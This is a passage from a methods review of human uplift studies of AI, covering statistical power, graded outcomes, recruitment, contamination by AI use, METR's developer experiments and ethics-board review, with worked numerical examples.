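Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend an equivalence test when a result is not significant. Researchers set bounds in advance and test whether the effect lies within them. In a misuse study, the upper bound matters most. The Active Site result would have fallen within an upper bound of three times the control rate, but not within a bound of twice that rate. Two more completions in the AI arm would have put it outside the threefold bound as well, by raising the ratio to 1.18 and the top of its interval to about 3.5.

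### What graded outcomes added

On the cell culture task, comparing times to success gave a clearer result than comparing pass rates. Half the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half the control arm by day 45. A one-sided comparison of times to success gave P = 0.012, against 0.059 for the pass/fail comparison. The pass/fail analysis counts a success in week three the same as one in week eight, so it ignores much of the difference between the arms.

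Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of people reached the step in the AI arm than in the control arm. These results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. Hong and colleagues then used ordinal regression, which takes account of the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. They estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

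Intermediate outcomes add information only when participants differ on them. The researchers chose one milestone for each task in advance, but most came late in the procedure. On virus production, only 13% of participants in each arm reached the milestone, so reaching it was almost as rare as succeeding at the task.

Combining tasks also gets more from the data. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that estimated the effect on each task partly from results on the others, while allowing for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (if the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range). The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%.

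For the core tasks together, the statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, but the observed ratio was 0.79. The higher figure comes from tasks on which the AI arm did better, so it is convincing only if AI affects the tasks in similar ways. That may not be true, because participants' chat logs suggest that the AI models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes about cloning.

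Progress can also be a poor predictor of completion. On molecular cloning, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last. In a study of misuse, the last step may be the one that matters, since a person who completes only the earlier steps has not made a weapon.

When a pass/fail outcome depends on whether a measured quantity is above a threshold, researchers can gain power by using the measurements themselves to estimate the proportion of people who pass. Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020) describe a method for doing this in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*. The gain in power is equivalent to increasing the sample size by more than 30%.

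### Choosing the outcome in advance

Researchers who turn to time, steps or partial credit after a disappointing pass/fail result may find a difference by chance, as they may when they split the data into many subgroups. The pooled Bayesian analysis in the Active Site trial, which the researchers label post hoc, is open to this objection because they devised it after low completion rates had left the main analysis with little power.

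The objection applies only to graded outcomes that researchers choose late. They can avoid it by preregistering a graded outcome, which means filing a dated plan that names the outcome before they collect data. They can also change the plan later if they do not yet know which participants were in which arm, because without that knowledge they cannot choose a change because it makes AI look better or worse.

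Hong and colleagues made two such changes before they saw the results by arm. They lowered the threshold for success on virus production because the original one had proved unrealistic with the materials participants received. They also replaced the test they had originally registered, which relies on a bell-curve approximation, with Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts and suits rare successes better. The second change mattered for cell culture, where the original test, in its simplest form, would have given P = 0.04 instead of 0.059. If they had chosen the test after seeing those results, readers would have had good reason to distrust the choice.

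Medical researchers have faced the same problem with recovery scales. *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials* reanalyzed a large head-injury trial using every level of the scale instead of splitting outcomes into good and bad. The ordinal analysis extracted 2 to 2.5 times as much information and turned a non-significant result into a highly significant one. A skeptic could object that researchers switched methods late because the new one gave a better result. In a later stroke trial, described in *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale*, researchers made the ordinal analysis primary and settled their plan shortly before they locked the data. The gain was equivalent to more than doubling the sample.

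The protocol for another trial, *Randomized Evaluation of Surgery in Elderly with Traumatic Acute SubDural Hematoma*, also specifies a graded analysis in advance, because many patients have no realistic chance of crossing the threshold between a bad outcome and a good one. Much the same was true of novices attempting the core tasks.

Preregistration is harder when the plan contains sensitive details. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes hold such plans in restricted archives and review the methods before data collection. They also oppose strict corrections for testing many outcomes, because these can hide real risks, and recommend that researchers report both corrected and uncorrected results. Gipiškis and colleagues, by contrast, recommend a stricter significance threshold.

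### A study of ten people

Some researchers doubt that laboratory uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without finished. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. Because one person without AI finished on the first attempt, all five people with AI would have had to finish on that attempt for the difference to be statistically significant.

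Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather record in detail how people use AI and where they get stuck. In early trials, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A significance test would not reveal this problem, and knowing about it could suggest ways to limit misuse. But researchers can use larger samples to deal with variation between people, and a regulator may still need an estimate of the effect's size.

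One proposed rule of thumb sets the sample size at one divided by the probability that a would-be attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the AI arm should have about 100 people. The rule's proponents consider this enough to detect a kind of success that occurs 1% of the time, but 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success. A 95% chance takes about 300.

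Their advice on choosing a task is more useful. They recommend one that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any success with AI stands out. This works well if AI greatly improves performance, since detecting a rise from 5% to 50% takes only about 15 people per arm. But the same task is a very poor choice if AI only doubles a 5% success rate.

They also recommend dividing a task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the Active Site trial, participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the trial could not measure whether AI would have helped those who failed at cell culture with virus production.

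### A study on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with fewer people. The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organizations, gave 57 novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one long task in one of these two conditions.

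AI raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Success without AI was as rare as in the Active Site trial, but the effect was large and the ten people who alternated each answered many questions. Detecting a rise from 5% to 17% takes about 100 independent answers with AI and 100 without. But answers from the same person are not independent, and ten people are a small basis for conclusions about novices in general.

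Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit on three benchmarks where a question could have several correct options, by counting how many options a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. People with AI were closer to the right answer at every point the researchers checked. The exception to the overall pattern was a long virology task, on which people scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone doing that task had received the key scientific paper, which may have left less for AI to contribute.

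Low power alone probably does not explain why the Active Site trial found a much smaller effect. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised completion of its core tasks from 6.6% to about 23%, an increase the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting. A more likely explanation is that knowing an answer is only part of hands-on work. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

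### Reporting power

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its formal criteria cover benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies. Under this advice, reports should make clear what an experiment does and does not have enough power to show, especially when a limited budget has kept the sample small. The advice does not specify a minimum power or a format. A report could follow it by giving the minimum detectable effect. For the Active Site trial, that is a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 22%.

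Under the main standard, developers should also state which results would have led them to judge a model more dangerous, and whether they registered this in advance. In one of its invented examples, a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices counts toward a higher risk rating. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a trial with about 26 people per arm would have 80% power to detect a 30-point gain. McCaslin and colleagues do not ask developers to justify the threshold by the sample size they can afford, and a developer who did so could miss a smaller gain that still mattered.

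## Recruiting experts and people willing to work without AI

A sample-size calculation is of little use if researchers cannot recruit enough participants. Many evaluations need working professionals, who are few, busy and expensive. During 2025, more of them also became unwilling to work without AI, even for pay.

### Small pools and strict eligibility

For its first developer study, METR searched GitHub for contributors to the 250 most popular projects and to others with AI-related tags, keeping those who had contributed at least five changes in the previous three months. It also recruited through Reddit and its own contacts. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 51 developers filled in an interest form. METR selected about 20 of them, and several dropped out early, leaving 16 in the data.

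To take part, developers needed at least a year of professional experience and six months as an active maintainer of an open-source project. The project needed at least 3,000 lines of code, a supply of fairly independent tasks, and either 500 stars (a measure of popularity on GitHub) or approval from METR's staff. Participants had to commit at least 20 hours, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% change in task time would take about 88 developers. Recruiting that many looks difficult given these numbers, since METR would have needed about 280 interest forms if the same fraction of candidates made it into the data.

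Even companies with large user panels lose most candidates. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) used a panel run by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, to survey developers with at least three years of professional experience and one year of using AI assistants. The 3,000 invitations led to 165 clicks and 56 completed responses, a yield of just under 2%. At that rate, a study that needs 126 people has to invite about 6,750. It would probably have to invite more if it required weeks of recorded work, which is much more demanding than answering a questionnaire.

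More people drop away once a study begins. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, drew on the same panel and required active use of a particular code editor and its AI assistant. Twenty-nine developers qualified, but only 15 actively engaged with the tool, even though the study did not ask them to give up AI.

A low response rate also makes it harder to know whom the participants represent. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, although it paid most respondents an average of $200. METR warns that its results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias, meaning that the people who replied may differ from those who did not in ways that affect the answers.

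### Students and crowd workers in place of experts

Researchers who cannot get experts often recruit people with similar backgrounds. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied AI in legal work with law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly". Students are also easier to schedule, and a class can supply dozens at once.

Substituting law students for lawyers can change a trial's result. Less skilled people gained more from AI in several of the experiments described earlier, and law students lack the experience that lets a lawyer spot a bad citation or ignore a weak suggestion. Suppose AI raises students' marks by 15 points and lawyers' by 5, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. A trial would then need 28 students per arm or 252 lawyers per arm. The student trial would overstate the benefit to lawyers threefold, and recruiting more students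 would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

Researchers studying misuse cannot recruit real attackers, so they have to use students, professionals or domain experts instead. Paskov and colleagues point out that these groups differ from real adversaries in motivation, incentives and constraints. The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess. A student may give up on a tedious procedure that a committed attacker would repeat for months, so a study could miss help that AI would have given the attacker. But a biology student may also follow an AI model's instructions more competently than most attackers would. Decisions about misuse often depend on what a few unusually capable or determined people could do, which is hard to infer from the average student's performance.

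Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks, are the cheapest substitute for experts. They suit tasks that need no specialist knowledge, such as judging chatbot replies. For expert work, they lack the training, and they usually work at home on their own computers, where researchers cannot block AI tools or easily watch for them. A control arm recruited this way may therefore include many people who use AI, and researchers can calculate how much this affects the results.

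### METR's late-2025 experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's second developer experiment had problems because its participants liked AI too much. The first study had found that AI slowed developers down. In August 2025 METR began a larger study with newer tools, recruiting ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, some smaller and less mature than those in the first study.

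Developers again submitted their own tasks for METR to randomize, but the pay was $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Developers | Estimated change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero. Judging by their widths, the experiment had 80% power to detect a reduction of about 33% for the returning developers and 16% for the new ones. That alone would make the results inconclusive, but METR sees a more serious problem in how people and tasks entered the experiment.

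A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing, and some declined to take part for this reason. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it, and wrote: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

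METR mainly blames rising expectations of AI, but thinks the lower pay contributed. AI tools improved and pay fell between the two studies, so the data cannot separate the two causes.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This loss happens after randomization, so it makes the two conditions less comparable. Suppose five tasks take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours without AI, and AI halves each of these times. If a developer abandons the ten-hour task whenever AI is forbidden, the no-AI average falls from 4 hours to 2.5, while the average with AI stays at 2. AI then appears to save 20% of the time instead of 50%.

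Task time became harder to measure because developers often worked on something unrelated while an AI agent ran, and some struggled to say how long each task had taken. Others reported that the finished work differed between conditions, for example in how much documentation or testing they had added. Some chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, so time saved on those tasks may not translate into more valuable work.

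METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers, and only very weak evidence of how much that benefit had grown since early 2025. It also notes that only a minority of developers seemed to refuse and only a minority of tasks seemed to be withheld, which limits the bias.

Calling the estimate a lower bound assumes that developers can tell where AI helps most. In the first study, they expected AI to cut task time by 24% on average, but it slowed them down. They could still be right about which tasks benefit most. TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the reanalysis described earlier, gives some support for this, although its choice of cutoff weakens the evidence. The estimate is therefore probably a lower bound, but the size of METR's bias is unknown.

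### Why a larger sample does not remove the bias

Suppose 100 developers each have seven ordinary tasks and three that suit AI well. Every task takes the same amount of time without AI, and AI saves the following share of that time.

| Developers | Ordinary tasks | Tasks that suit AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 occasional AI users | 5% | 30% |
| 20 heavy AI users | 20% | 60% |

Across all 1,000 tasks, the average saving is 16.4%. If half the heavy users refuse to take part, the average for the remaining tasks is 14.7%. If every participant then withholds two of the three tasks that suit AI, it falls to 10.0%. Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks that developers submit, but the average saving on those tasks is 6.4 percentage points lower than the average across all 1,000.

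A study with a standard error of 5 points would typically report a saving of about 10%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 20%, which includes the true value of 16.4%. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error and narrows the interval to about 5% to 15%, which excludes the true value, so the larger study is more likely to mislead readers even though it looks more convincing.

The typical total error is √(standard error² + bias²). The larger sample reduces it from 8.1 points to 6.9, but adding more participants cannot reduce it below the bias of 6.4 points if they join and withhold tasks in the same way.

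Knowing which tasks and people are missing would help more. Researchers could ask developers to list every task they expect to do, with predicted times, and to mark those they will not submit. If some submitted tasks resemble the withheld ones, researchers can give those more weight in the analysis. In the example, giving triple weight to each submitted task that suits AI would recover the 14.7%. Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of task that developers withhold entirely, or for the heavy users who never joined. To account for those users, researchers would need at least a short survey of people who decline.

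### Contamination and non-use

People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. Participants in an internet-only control arm can open a chatbot in another browser tab.

Contamination, the use of AI by people assigned to work without it, makes the control arm more like the AI arm. Non-use in the AI arm has the same effect from the other side. Let c be the share of controls who use AI, u the share of the AI arm who do not, and δ the average effect of using it. If the people who break the assignment would gain as much from AI as everyone else, AI raises the average score by cδ in the control arm and by (1 − u)δ in the AI arm. The measured effect is the difference:

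measured effect = (1 − u)δ − cδ = (1 − c − u) × δ

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − c − u)².

In the example of the report marked out of 100, AI adds 10 points and a trial needs 63 people per arm. If 20% of controls use AI and 10% of the AI arm do not, the measured effect falls to 0.7 × 10, or 7 points. The trial then needs 1/0.7², or about 2.04, times as many people, which is 129 per arm. With only 63 per arm, it would have about 50% power.

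| Controls who use AI | AI arm who do not | Share of the effect measured | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 63 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 99 |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 129 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 252 |

If researchers know c and u, they can divide the measured effect by (1 − c − u) to estimate the effect of using AI. This removes the dilution but does not restore the lost power, because the division enlarges the standard error by the same factor.

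The formula can be too optimistic because the control participants most tempted to use AI may be those who gain most from it. Suppose a fifth of people gain 30 points and the rest gain 5, so the average gain is still 10. If everyone in the first group uses AI regardless of assignment, the control arm gains 6 points and the measured effect is 4 instead of the 8 the formula gives. Detecting a 4-point effect takes 393 people per arm.

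Non-use is sometimes part of what a study should measure. A human uplift study measures the effect of access to a tool, and that effect depends partly on how many people choose to use it. In METR's first study, developers could decline to use AI on tasks that allowed it, so the result was relevant to an employer deciding whether to permit AI. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do for someone determined to use it should correct for non-use or require participants to use the tool.

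Researchers also have to decide what counts as AI. METR's first study banned generative AI in the no-AI condition but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. As AI spreads through ordinary software, a control arm without any AI becomes harder to create and less representative of how people work.

The interviewed experts suggested restricted laptops, network blocks on AI sites, monitoring, and incentives to comply. They also worried about spillovers, in which participants with AI share what they learn with those without it. Scheduling the arms at different times or recruiting from scattered places reduces this risk. METR asked developers in its first study to record their screens, which let it check compliance, though reviewing recordings takes time.

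Another suggestion was an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This gives an estimate of c, though probably a low one. The experts proposed that researchers then exclude the data of those who confess, but this can bias the result more than keeping the data would. Suppose the fifth of controls who cheat are weaker participants who would average 34 unaided, while the others average 54. AI adds 10 points for everyone, so the true effect is 10. With the cheaters included, the measured effect is 8. Without them, the control average is 54 against 60 in the AI arm, and the measured effect falls to 6, because the AI arm still includes weaker participants. It is usually safer to compare everyone as originally assigned and report c alongside the result.

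### Changing the pay, the tasks or the unit of randomization

METR proposes several changes to its design, and the simplest is to pay more. For example, a developer who values an hour at $100 might already plan to do a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer submits it at $50 an hour, there is an even chance that AI will be allowed. With AI, the developer earns $100 for work already planned. Without it, the developer earns $1,000 but works 18 extra hours, valued at $1,800. Submitting the task therefore loses the developer $350 on average. If the task took 2.5 hours without AI, submitting it would gain the developer about $88 on average. A developer who reasons this way submits the second task and withholds the first, which is the pattern METR saw.

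At $150 an hour, both tasks are worth submitting, but the first is worth more because the developer earns $3,000 if AI is forbidden. Very high hourly pay could therefore fill a study with tasks that AI shortens. Paying a fixed amount per task would avoid this, but it might lead developers to split their work into small pieces or lower their standards. METR cited this risk when it chose hourly pay for its first study.

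Recruiting people to work without AI will probably become more expensive as AI improves, because doing without it will take more extra effort. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, an AI model guessed the respondents' salaries, and some answers exceeded the respondent's whole estimated salary. But if the figure is even roughly right, a modest fee will not persuade many people to go without AI for long.

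Short, intensive studies require participants to spend less time without AI. A developer who refuses to give up AI for half of their work over two months might agree to give it up for a day, and researchers can supervise a day's work much more closely. But these studies cannot include projects that take weeks, which AI agents may change the most.

When researchers fix the tasks and every participant attempts them, participants cannot withhold the ones that suit AI. Quality is also easier to compare when everyone is trying to produce the same thing. However, fixed tasks are less realistic. METR had let developers choose their own tasks because earlier experiments often used artificial ones, such as writing a very basic web server, which are unlike most software work and probably resemble much of what AI models saw in training. Fixed tasks also do not stop people from refusing to join.

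One of METR's proposals is to randomize whole developers, so that each has AI for every task or for none. This prevents people from holding back a particular task for fear of losing AI on it. It is the weakest of METR's proposals, because someone who objects to doing half their tasks without AI will object more to doing all of them without it. METR expects this to worsen the selection bias in which developers take part.

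Randomizing developers instead of tasks also greatly reduces statistical power. Suppose 57 developers do 14 tasks each, the intraclass correlation is 0.30, and AI helps everyone equally. The minimum detectable effect is about 0.17 standard deviations when tasks are randomized and about 0.44 when developers are. Randomizing developers would require nearly seven times as many developers to match the power of randomizing tasks.

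Companies can sometimes avoid asking for volunteers. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that many companies already introduce new tools in phases. If a company randomly chooses which teams get a tool first, the teams still waiting form a control arm, and nobody has to give up something they already use. This works for a new product inside a willing company, but it cannot provide a control arm without AI if employees already have older AI tools.

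METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of how people work. These methods don't require anyone to stop using AI, but they don't show directly what the same people would have done without it. Questionnaires are a poor replacement for a control arm when people badly misjudge their own speed. In METR's first study, developers still wrongly believed afterward that AI had made them 20% faster.

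### Comparing a newer AI with an older one

If few people will work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary which model they get. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, included no repeat of the experiment comparing work with and without AI. On November 30, METR published a pilot that gave everyone AI and varied the model instead.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing AI model). METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

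The pilot combines several of METR's proposed remedies. The session was short, and the task was fixed, so participants could not hold back work that suited the newer model. Nobody had to work without AI, and a day with a slightly outdated assistant is easier to accept than a day with none. But the result covers only one task with a clear numerical goal, and recruiting more participants for it would not show how much the newer model helps with other research.

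The figure of 1.8 compares people's speed with Fable 5 to their speed with Opus 4.6. Estimating how much faster they are with Fable 5 than without AI also requires knowing how Opus 4.6 affects their speed. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they are without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.9 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 makes them 1.6 times as fast. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if both come from similar people and tasks, and the uncertainty in each adds to the uncertainty of the result.

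Comparing models also requires the older one to remain available and unchanged. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers were preparing a study when their model began refusing more requests after an update, and they could no longer get the earlier version. AI developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to fixed versions for the length of a study.

For a decision about releasing a model, comparing it with what people already have may be more relevant than comparing it with no AI. But the reference point then moves with every release. An expert in the interviews called this a "boiling frog" problem, because a series of small steps can hide a large total change. If each of four successive models raises the success rate at a dangerous task by 20% over the one before, the rate more than doubles, but each trial comparing a model with its predecessor would have to detect a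 rise of only 20%. Trials with too little power to detect that could miss the increase all four times.

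## Ethics review and consent

Before recruiting anyone for an uplift study, researchers may need approval from an ethics board, a committee that checks how a study treats its participants. US regulations call it an institutional review board. It has at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

A US institutional review board has to find that the risks to participants are as low as sound research design allows, and reasonable given what researchers could learn. It also checks that researchers select people fairly, obtain informed consent and protect privacy. A board could therefore raise concerns about a study with too few participants to answer its research question, because it would use people's time and data for little gain in knowledge.

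### Which studies the US rules cover

The main US policy is the Common Rule, which applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces the rule in *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

Research here means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that tests an AI assistant with its employees only to decide whether to buy it is probably not doing research, but an evaluator who plans to publish findings on how AI affects programmers probably is.

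A human subject is a living person about whom researchers collect information, either through contact with that person or from identifiable private records. Participants in an uplift study qualify because researchers measure how well they perform. Experts who only grade a model's answers may not qualify, since the information collected is about the model.

The policy does not count authorized operational work for intelligence, defense or other national security missions as research. Some government tests of whether AI helps attackers may therefore fall outside it.

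### Exempt, expedited and full-board review

Some research on people is exempt from most of the policy. One exemption covers studies that use only tests, surveys, interviews or observation of public behavior. For example, a review board found the interviews by Paskov and colleagues exempt, but these were interviews with experts about uplift studies, not an uplift study itself.

An experiment that gives people an AI to use usually needs a different exemption, for "benign behavioral interventions". Participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass them. Researchers may collect data through spoken or written responses or through audio and video recordings. If participants are identifiable and disclosing their responses could harm them, a board must review the privacy protections.

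In guidance published by HHS (2017), an advisory committee interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. If the intervention and the data collection are hard to separate, the whole activity should be that short. They are usually hard to separate in AI evaluations, because people use the AI while producing the work that researchers score. The 21-minute email task in the Argentine experiment would probably qualify if someone ran it in the US, but a several-week coding study would not.

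The longer study would normally take the expedited route, in which one or more experienced board members review the application without a meeting. To qualify, the study must pose only minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life or routine examinations. It must also fit the categories listed by HHS (1998), which include research on behavior, human factors evaluations and recordings made for research.

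Other studies go to the full board, which votes at a meeting and normally reviews them again at least once a year. Only the full board can reject a study.

| Study | Likely US route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour writing task with anonymous scores | Exempt | Brief and harmless |
| Comparison of two ordinary ways of teaching programming | Often exempt | Normal educational practice |
| Two-month coding study with screen recordings | Expedited | Too long for the exemption, but low risk |
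| Three-day laboratory task for novices | Expedited or full board | Depends on the materials and supervision |
| Classified study of AI misuse | Full board, if the policy applies | Expedited review is not allowed |

Most studies do not go to the full institutional review board (IRB). At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of applications were exempt, 23% were expedited and 3% went to the full board, according to its *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

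### Private organizations and other countries

A private AI company or nonprofit that pays for its own study is usually outside the Common Rule, though state laws may still apply. Romero-Severson and colleagues obtained board approval and written consent for their study at Los Alamos. They acknowledge that research without federal funding may not need formal review, but recommend it anyway because it helps establish the legitimacy of this kind of research.

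Many journals refuse original data from projects that lacked review board approval, as Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) point out in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*. A university partner will also usually need approval under its own rules. Organizations without a board can use an outside one.

In the UK, universities and research funders require ethics review for most studies of people, but no general law requires private companies to seek it for studies of coding or office work. Studies that recruit National Health Service patients go through a separate review system. EU countries have their own laws on medical research, and university policies cover much of the other research.

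Data protection law in the EU and the UK applies to private companies, whoever funds the study. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, consent must be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer. A company that records its staff may therefore need a legal basis other than consent.

### How long approval takes

Universities usually measure review time from submission to approval, which leaves out the time researchers spend preparing the application. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) compares the university's times with national medians for accredited research programs. UT Southwestern's *New Study Median Turnaround Time* and Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* give figures for two medical institutions.

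| Median days to approval | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited programs, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Indiana University, by quarter, July 2024 to March 2025 | 9 to 13 | 17 to 22.5 | 14 to 39 |
| UT Southwestern, by month, December 2023 to December 2024 | 9 to 25 | 24 to 51 | 38 to 85 |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | Not given | 62 | 59 |

Expedited review is a type of procedure and is not necessarily faster than full-board review. At Mount Sinai it took slightly longer, and the median expedited time had risen from 42 days in 2023. Medical centers handle many complicated studies, so their times may be a poor guide for a coding experiment. But at any institution, a few applications take far longer than the median. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* reports that expedited approval at one academic medical institution took 51 days on average and up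 to 341.

Preparing an application can take longer than reviewing it. Patel and colleagues followed a low-risk study of nurses at 14 hospitals. After receiving the study documents, the hospitals took an average of 45 business days to apply. Boards took 14 days to approve the study, and the hospitals took another 30 to start it. Review took about a sixth of the total time. The hospitals had staggered start dates, so some had little reason to hurry, and other obligations delayed two of the hospitals.

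Researchers spend some of the time between submission and approval answering the board's questions. Dutch medical committees took a median of 98 days to approve ordinary research in 2019, but held the applications for a median of only 50 days, according to *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands*. At the World Health Organization, the committee reviewing Ebola studies took a median of five working days to reach a first decision, the applicants took seven to respond, and the committee took four more to approve the study, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*.

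Research at several sites has to wait for the slowest board. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports 34 decisions from many boards on two study plans. The median decision took 38.5 days, but a quarter took 83 days or more. If a study needed approval from five such boards working independently, the chance that at least one would take that long would be 76% (1 − 0.75⁵).

Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that design, ethics review, the experiment and interpretation together take weeks to months. Review may be a small part of that time for a short writing study.

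### What makes AI evaluations harder to approve

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting screen recordings, chat logs and records of mouse and keyboard activity to check compliance and understand how participants get their results with AI. It also recommends sharing data on individual participants so that others can reuse it.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile with privacy. A recording of a programmer's screen may show passwords, private messages or an employer's code, including material from colleagues who never agreed to take part. Removing the programmer's name does not make the recording anonymous. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording only the task window, letting participants pause or delete recordings, and publishing scores instead of raw video. The consent form should state who will see the recordings,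 how long researchers will keep them and whether the AI provider will receive participants' prompts.

Detailed logging may also affect how a study is reviewed. The federal advisory committee says that data from a device such as a fitness tracker does not fit the exemption for benign behavioral interventions. Chat logs seem to fit because they contain participants' own written responses. It is less clear whether automatic records of idle time fit, so researchers should ask the board before assuming that their study is exempt.

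Employees are convenient participants, but they may worry that refusing will annoy a manager or that a low score will damage their careers. The federal rules bar expedited review when identifiable responses could harm someone's employability, unless researchers make the privacy risk minimal. In the study of nurses, supervisors could not help obtain consent and had to leave the room while consent was being obtained at a staff meeting. Researchers evaluating AI could exclude supervisors in the same way and give the employer only group results. Students need similar protection when their own teacher runs the study.

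Under the Common Rule, ethics boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research. A board reviewing a misuse study can assess whether a laboratory task might injure a participant, but researchers need a separate security review to assess whether the published results might help an attacker.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend laboratory tasks that remain safe if participants make any likely mistake, with observers present throughout. Constant observation makes accidents less likely but reduces participants' privacy.

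Deception also limits a study's options for ethics review. Suppose researchers secretly add errors to an assistant's advice to see whether people notice. The study can use the exemption for benign behavioral interventions only if participants agree in advance that researchers may mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's nature or purpose. Researchers can get this agreement without revealing the errors, but it will make some participants more suspicious than ordinary users.

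Changing the model can require further approval. For nonexempt research, the Common Rule requires researchers to get approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard. If the protocol names a model and the provider withdraws it, researchers may need an amendment before they can use another.

Minor amendments can go through expedited review. Indiana's quarterly medians for all amendments were two to five days. Monthly medians at Virginia Commonwealth University were nine to 13 days in early 2026, according to its *HRPP Metrics for January* (2026). At Mount Sinai in 2024, the median was seven days for expedited amendments but 36 for those that went to the full board. A 36-day pause would be very disruptive in an eight-week trial.

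### Is the review proportionate?

Critics reasonably argue that the burden of reviewing low-risk studies outweighs the benefit. A person who writes an email with a chatbot faces little danger, and a delay can leave researchers testing a model that few people still use. No board objected to either of the two study plans sent to many boards. In the study of nurses, 13 boards independently reviewed the same low-risk protocol, and none required revisions. They used different procedures, with expedited approval at 12 of the 14 hospitals and full-board review at the other two.

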